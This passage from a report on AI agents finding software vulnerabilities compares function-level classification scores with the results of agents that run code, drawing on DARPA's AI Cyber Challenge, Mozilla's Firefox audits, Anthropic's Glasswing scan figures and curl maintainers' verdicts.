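If choosing where to look is a large part of the problem, agents should do better when someone narrows the search. The bug study by Paina and colleagues tests this fairly directly. When they asked coding agents to audit a whole repository, the agents reported only a few bugs and found less than 1% of those on the list.

The researchers then divided each repository into small groups of files and had the agent review each group in a separate session, though it could still consult the rest of the code. This increased the share of listed bugs it found roughly tenfold. The agent had evidently been missing many bugs that it could recognise once it had to look at the relevant files.

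Dividing the files may not account for the whole gain, because the separate sessions also used more computation and each came with an overview of the project and information about related functions. Within this setup, GPT-5.6 Luna found 5.3% of the listed bugs at its lowest reasoning effort and 17.3% at its highest, while its precision, the share of its reports that matched a listed bug, stayed at about 7%.

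Code review narrows the search further. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, gave agents 265 real code changes that had introduced vulnerabilities into projects such as Firefox and OpenSSL. The agents could read the whole repository and had no description of the flaw, but they knew which change to review. Each change covered at most 30 files and 2,000 lines.

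The eight models identified between 32.5% and 78.1% of the vulnerabilities, with Grok 4.6 and GPT-6 Sol doing best. To get credit, an agent had to explain the cause of the flaw, which is stricter than requiring it to name the right file. These scores are much higher than those on VLoc Bench, but the models are newer, the projects are different, and extra reports did not lower the main score. The comparison is therefore only weak evidence of how much the narrower search helped.

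In 68% of the misses, the agent reported a problem in a file that contained the vulnerability but explained it incorrectly. Under VLoc Bench's rules, naming such a file could have counted as a success. File F1 can therefore overstate how well an agent understands a flaw, although it also gives no credit for real flaws missing from the reference list. In these cases, Yang and colleagues had largely solved the search for the agents, but the agents still couldn't work out what was wrong with the code.

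## Why agents with poor function scores still find real flaws

Claude Opus 4.8 got fewer pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions right than a coin toss would. Yet an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, found 22 new vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks, according to *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). Both results can be correct. The pair test requires the model to judge every function and gives it no way to check its answers. An agent searching a codebase can run the program to test a suspected flaw, and needs to report only the flaws it confirms.

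### What running the code adds

An agent can start as a classifier does, by reading a function and judging whether something looks wrong. It can then read the callers, build the program, and write and run a test. If the program behaves normally, the agent can try a different test or drop the suspicion.

Running the program supplies calling context that nobody had to select in advance. A classifier given only TensorFlow's `ResizeOutputTensors` cannot determine whether any caller passes it zero, which would cause a division by zero. A test that enters through the library's public interface runs the real callers, and if they reject zero, the error never occurs. The test has to use the public interface because a direct call to the function can pass values that no real caller would.

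Testing also removes most false alarms, so a model that classifies functions poorly can still be part of an accurate system. In the invented codebase, 10 of the 20,000 functions are vulnerable. Suppose a model flags 90% of the vulnerable functions and 80% of the harmless ones, much as GPT-5.2 did on pairs. It raises 9 correct alarms and about 16,000 false ones. If testing confirms 6 of the 9 real flaws and wrongly confirms one false alarm in 8,000, the agent reports 8 flaws, of which 6 are real.

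In general, if t is the share of correct alarms that testing confirms and e is the share of false ones it wrongly confirms, then

precision = rtb / (rtb + fe(1 − b))

where r, f and b are again recall, the false positive rate and the base rate. A tiny e can make up for a very large f.

Repeated attempts help for the same reason. If each attempt has an independent chance p of finding a flaw, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p at 10%, 20 attempts have an 88% chance of finding the flaw. False suspicions also accumulate, but the agent can test and discard them, whereas a classifier whose answers vary between runs provides no way to check which answer is right.

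Mozilla uses a prompt that encourages over-flagging. According to its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, the core instruction tells the model that a particular part of the code contains a bug and asks it to find the bug and build a test case. A classifier given that instruction would probably flag everything.

### A competition with planted flaws

The US defence research agency DARPA held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. Seven teams' systems worked without human help for about 143 hours on real C and Java projects in which the organisers had planted 63 flaws. To prove a flaw, a system had to submit an input that made the program crash or otherwise misbehave. Together, the systems found 54 of the 63 (86%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They also found real flaws that nobody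 had planted. DARPA counted 18 at the time, and Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, later counted 25 across 10 projects.

Zhang and colleagues also tried ordinary fuzzing, which runs a program on many automatically altered inputs and watches for crashes. A fuzzer doesn't classify functions as vulnerable or safe, so it can't be scored on a function-level test. It still found 34 of the 63 planted flaws, although the researchers helped by giving it only the entry points that led to a flaw.

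The teams' systems found 22 flaws that the fuzzer missed. Zhang and colleagues attribute this largely to language models. For example, a model can work out how to build a valid PDF file or spreadsheet that reaches the flawed code, which random changes rarely produce. But 15 of the 22 flaws were in tasks that gave the system a recent code change to examine, and only seven came from searching a whole codebase.

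One part of the final resembled function-level classification. The systems received 13 warnings in the format that static analysis tools use and had to decide which were valid. Eight were valid, so accepting every warning would have given 8 correct answers. Two teams that relied mainly on a language model's judgement got 10 and 9 right. Two others relied mainly on finding an input that triggered the reported flaw. The eight verdicts they submitted between them were all correct, but this method gave them no way to reject the five invalid warnings.

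Testing also misses some real flaws. One planted flaw crashed the program only on the second run, so systems that ran each input once discarded valid evidence. Another was visible only with a particular error-checking tool, which just one team used successfully.

### Hundreds of bugs in Firefox

Mozilla had tried auditing code with GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the models only read the code and produced too many false alarms to use on a large scale. In early 2026, researchers at Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.6 scan nearly 6,000 C++ files and sent Mozilla 112 reports. These included 22 vulnerabilities, 14 of which Mozilla rated as high severity. Ben Asher and colleagues credit "task verifiers", tools that check whether the agent has achieved its goal and give it the result.

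Mozilla then built its own system on top of its fuzzing infrastructure. Each agent searched one file for bugs and ran test cases to check whether they were real. The system used Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had released only to selected organisations, and found 271 of the security bugs fixed in Firefox 150. Mozilla rated 180 high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. One bug in the same project had remained for 15 years because it appeared only when unusual conditions in distant parts of the browser coincided, so examining any single function would not reveal it.

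Mozilla usually bases a high rating on the type of memory error that AddressSanitizer reports, so the rating doesn't mean that Mozilla demonstrated a complete attack. An attacker would normally need several such bugs to take over the browser. Some tests also assume the attacker already controls one of Firefox's restricted processes.

It is unclear how much of the improvement since the read-only audits came from running code, because the models improved at the same time, and Mozilla credits both changes. People also played a large role. They helped choose which files to search, refined the prompts and sorted the results, and more than 100 people contributed code.

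### Scans of open-source projects

Anthropic has also used its models to scan open-source software on a much larger scale. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in May that Mythos Preview had scanned more than 1,000 projects and produced 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities. Outside security firms reproduce candidates and reassess their severity before reporting them, although Anthropic sends some straight to maintainers (the people who run a project). Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for all its Claude models as of November 2:

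| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Judged valid by those firms | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

If the firms' judgements are right, 94.2% is far higher precision than any function-level detector has achieved on realistic code. But the figure doesn't apply to all 37,966 candidates, because Anthropic prioritises those that look most serious, and more than 31,000 have had no outside review. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that "valid" includes duplicates and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix. Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went to maintainers without an independent check.

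In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security researcher Bruce Schneier (2026) was suspicious of the early figures, objecting that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was withholding the details. Anthropic says it withholds them to give maintainers time to fix the flaws. It publishes a digital fingerprint of each finding it has reported or plans to report. Outsiders can eventually use the fingerprints to check that the details haven't changed, but the fingerprints don't help anyone judge findings that are still secret.

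Garrity (2026), writing for VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, raised another doubt in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. About five months into the project, Anthropic's public list contained 247 withdrawn or duplicate findings and only 202 fixed ones. Withdrawn findings are not necessarily false alarms, since Anthropic also withdraws an entry when it edits the details and issues a new fingerprint. Severity is a clearer problem. Among findings with both ratings, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that way.

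### When a real bug isn't a vulnerability

The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet, have published unusually detailed assessments of AI vulnerability reports. In May 2026 they received the results of a Mythos scan of 178,000 lines of code, which listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, says in *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) that the maintainers accepted one, of low severity. He called the excitement about Mythos mostly marketing, but said that AI tools in general were much better at finding flaws than older code analysers.

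In November, Anthropic's free scanning service for open-source projects sent curl another 45 reports. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, describes the outcome.

| Maintainers' verdict | May | November |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 1 | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 1 | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 | 4 |
| Reported as vulnerabilities | 5 | 45 |

Only 11% of the November reports described a vulnerability, but 91% described a real problem. The reports came with test cases that reproduced the problems, so running the code probably filtered out most imaginary bugs, but it couldn't show whether a bug mattered for security. Stenberg says that AI reports often depend on strange combinations of options that no real application would use. The three false alarms in May concerned limitations that curl's documentation already described.

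A test shows what a program does, but deciding whether that behavior is a vulnerability also requires knowing what the developers promise and how people use the program. Projects can also change what they count as a vulnerability. Curl had recently raised its threshold for a low-severity vulnerability, so the November reports were held to a stricter standard than the May reports.

Theori, a security company that took part in DARPA's competition, reported a similarly large reduction in findings when it used its own product to scan 28 applications built by AI coding agents. The scans produced 8,827 detections, but only 434 (about 5%) remained after Theori removed duplicates and kept only the findings it could confirm with working tests, according to Help Net Security's *The AI code vulnerabilities that grow with your app*.

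### Why discovery counts don't give a detection rate

A detection rate is the number of flaws found divided by the number present. DARPA could calculate one because it knew how many flaws its organisers had planted, but the 86% combines the results of seven systems and doesn't account for the unplanted flaws they missed. Nobody can calculate a rate for Firefox or for Anthropic's scans, because nobody knows how many flaws the code contains.

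The May scan of curl found one vulnerability, but it probably missed others. Within weeks the project had confirmed twelve for its next release, and in October Stenberg (2026) announced fixes for another 22, including one of high severity. He doesn't say how many were already in the code in May.

More discoveries don't necessarily mean a better detector. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by an independent research group, found that high and critical vulnerabilities at 21 organisations were 262% above their 2025 level in May 2026. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for its models, so people were searching much harder. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos was clearly better than earlier models at exploiting known flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. It thought Mythos was more likely to help by raising fewer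 false alarms and rating severity better. At the time, models scored near the maximum on every benchmark Epoch AI knew of for finding flaws in source code. They still score far below the maximum on VLoc Bench, which was released three months later.

Comparing several models gives some idea of how much each one misses. In November 2026, the security company Echo ran Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 on the same three open-source projects. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that they produced 446 findings, which Echo cut to 121 by removing repeats, false alarms, unreachable code and documented behaviour. Of these 121, 100 were found by only one model, 20 by two models, and one by all three. On average, each model found about 48 of the 121, or 39%.

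The overlap also allows a rough estimate of what all three missed, similar to how ecologists estimate an animal population by recapturing marked animals. Suppose there are N flaws and each model independently finds any one of them with probability p. The expected counts are:

- found by exactly one model: 3p(1 − p)²N
- found by exactly two models: 3p²(1 − p)N

The second divided by the first is p / (1 − p). In Echo's figures, this ratio is 20 / 100, so p is 1/6. The chance that at least one model finds a flaw is then 1 − (5/6)³, or 42%, and N is 121 / 0.42, or about 290. The three models together would have missed roughly 170 flaws.

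The true number could be higher because some flaws are probably hard for every model. It could also be lower if some of the 100 findings reported by only one model were false alarms that Echo did not remove.

Echo concludes that different models notice different flaws, but some of the variation may be random. Contrast Security, which sells competing tools, scanned the same 50,000 lines three times with one AI scanner. According to SC Media, the runs agreed on only about 17% of findings, and on 25% with Anthropic's own scanning product. If a single model varies this much, low overlap between three models is unsurprising. This variation also means that a count from many runs can't show what one run would find.

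### What a low function score predicts

If an agent can build the program and test its suspicions, a low function score is therefore poor evidence that it will miss real flaws. The score may better predict how much work the agent will waste. If the model in the earlier example flagged 10% of harmless functions instead of 80%, the agent would still confirm the same six flaws but would test about 2,000 suspicions instead of 16,000.

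The function score should matter more when a test can't show whether a flaw is real. For example, whether a service can be overloaded depends on how many requests it is supposed to handle, and Theori's technology chief says this number often isn't in the code. The score should also matter more when someone wants to know whether a repair worked or whether code is safe. A model that flags most repaired functions is unreliable for these checks, even if it has found many flaws elsewhere.

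The evidence for this is indirect, because the pair tests and the searches mostly used different models. A fairer comparison would give the same models both tasks and repeat the search with and without the ability to run code.
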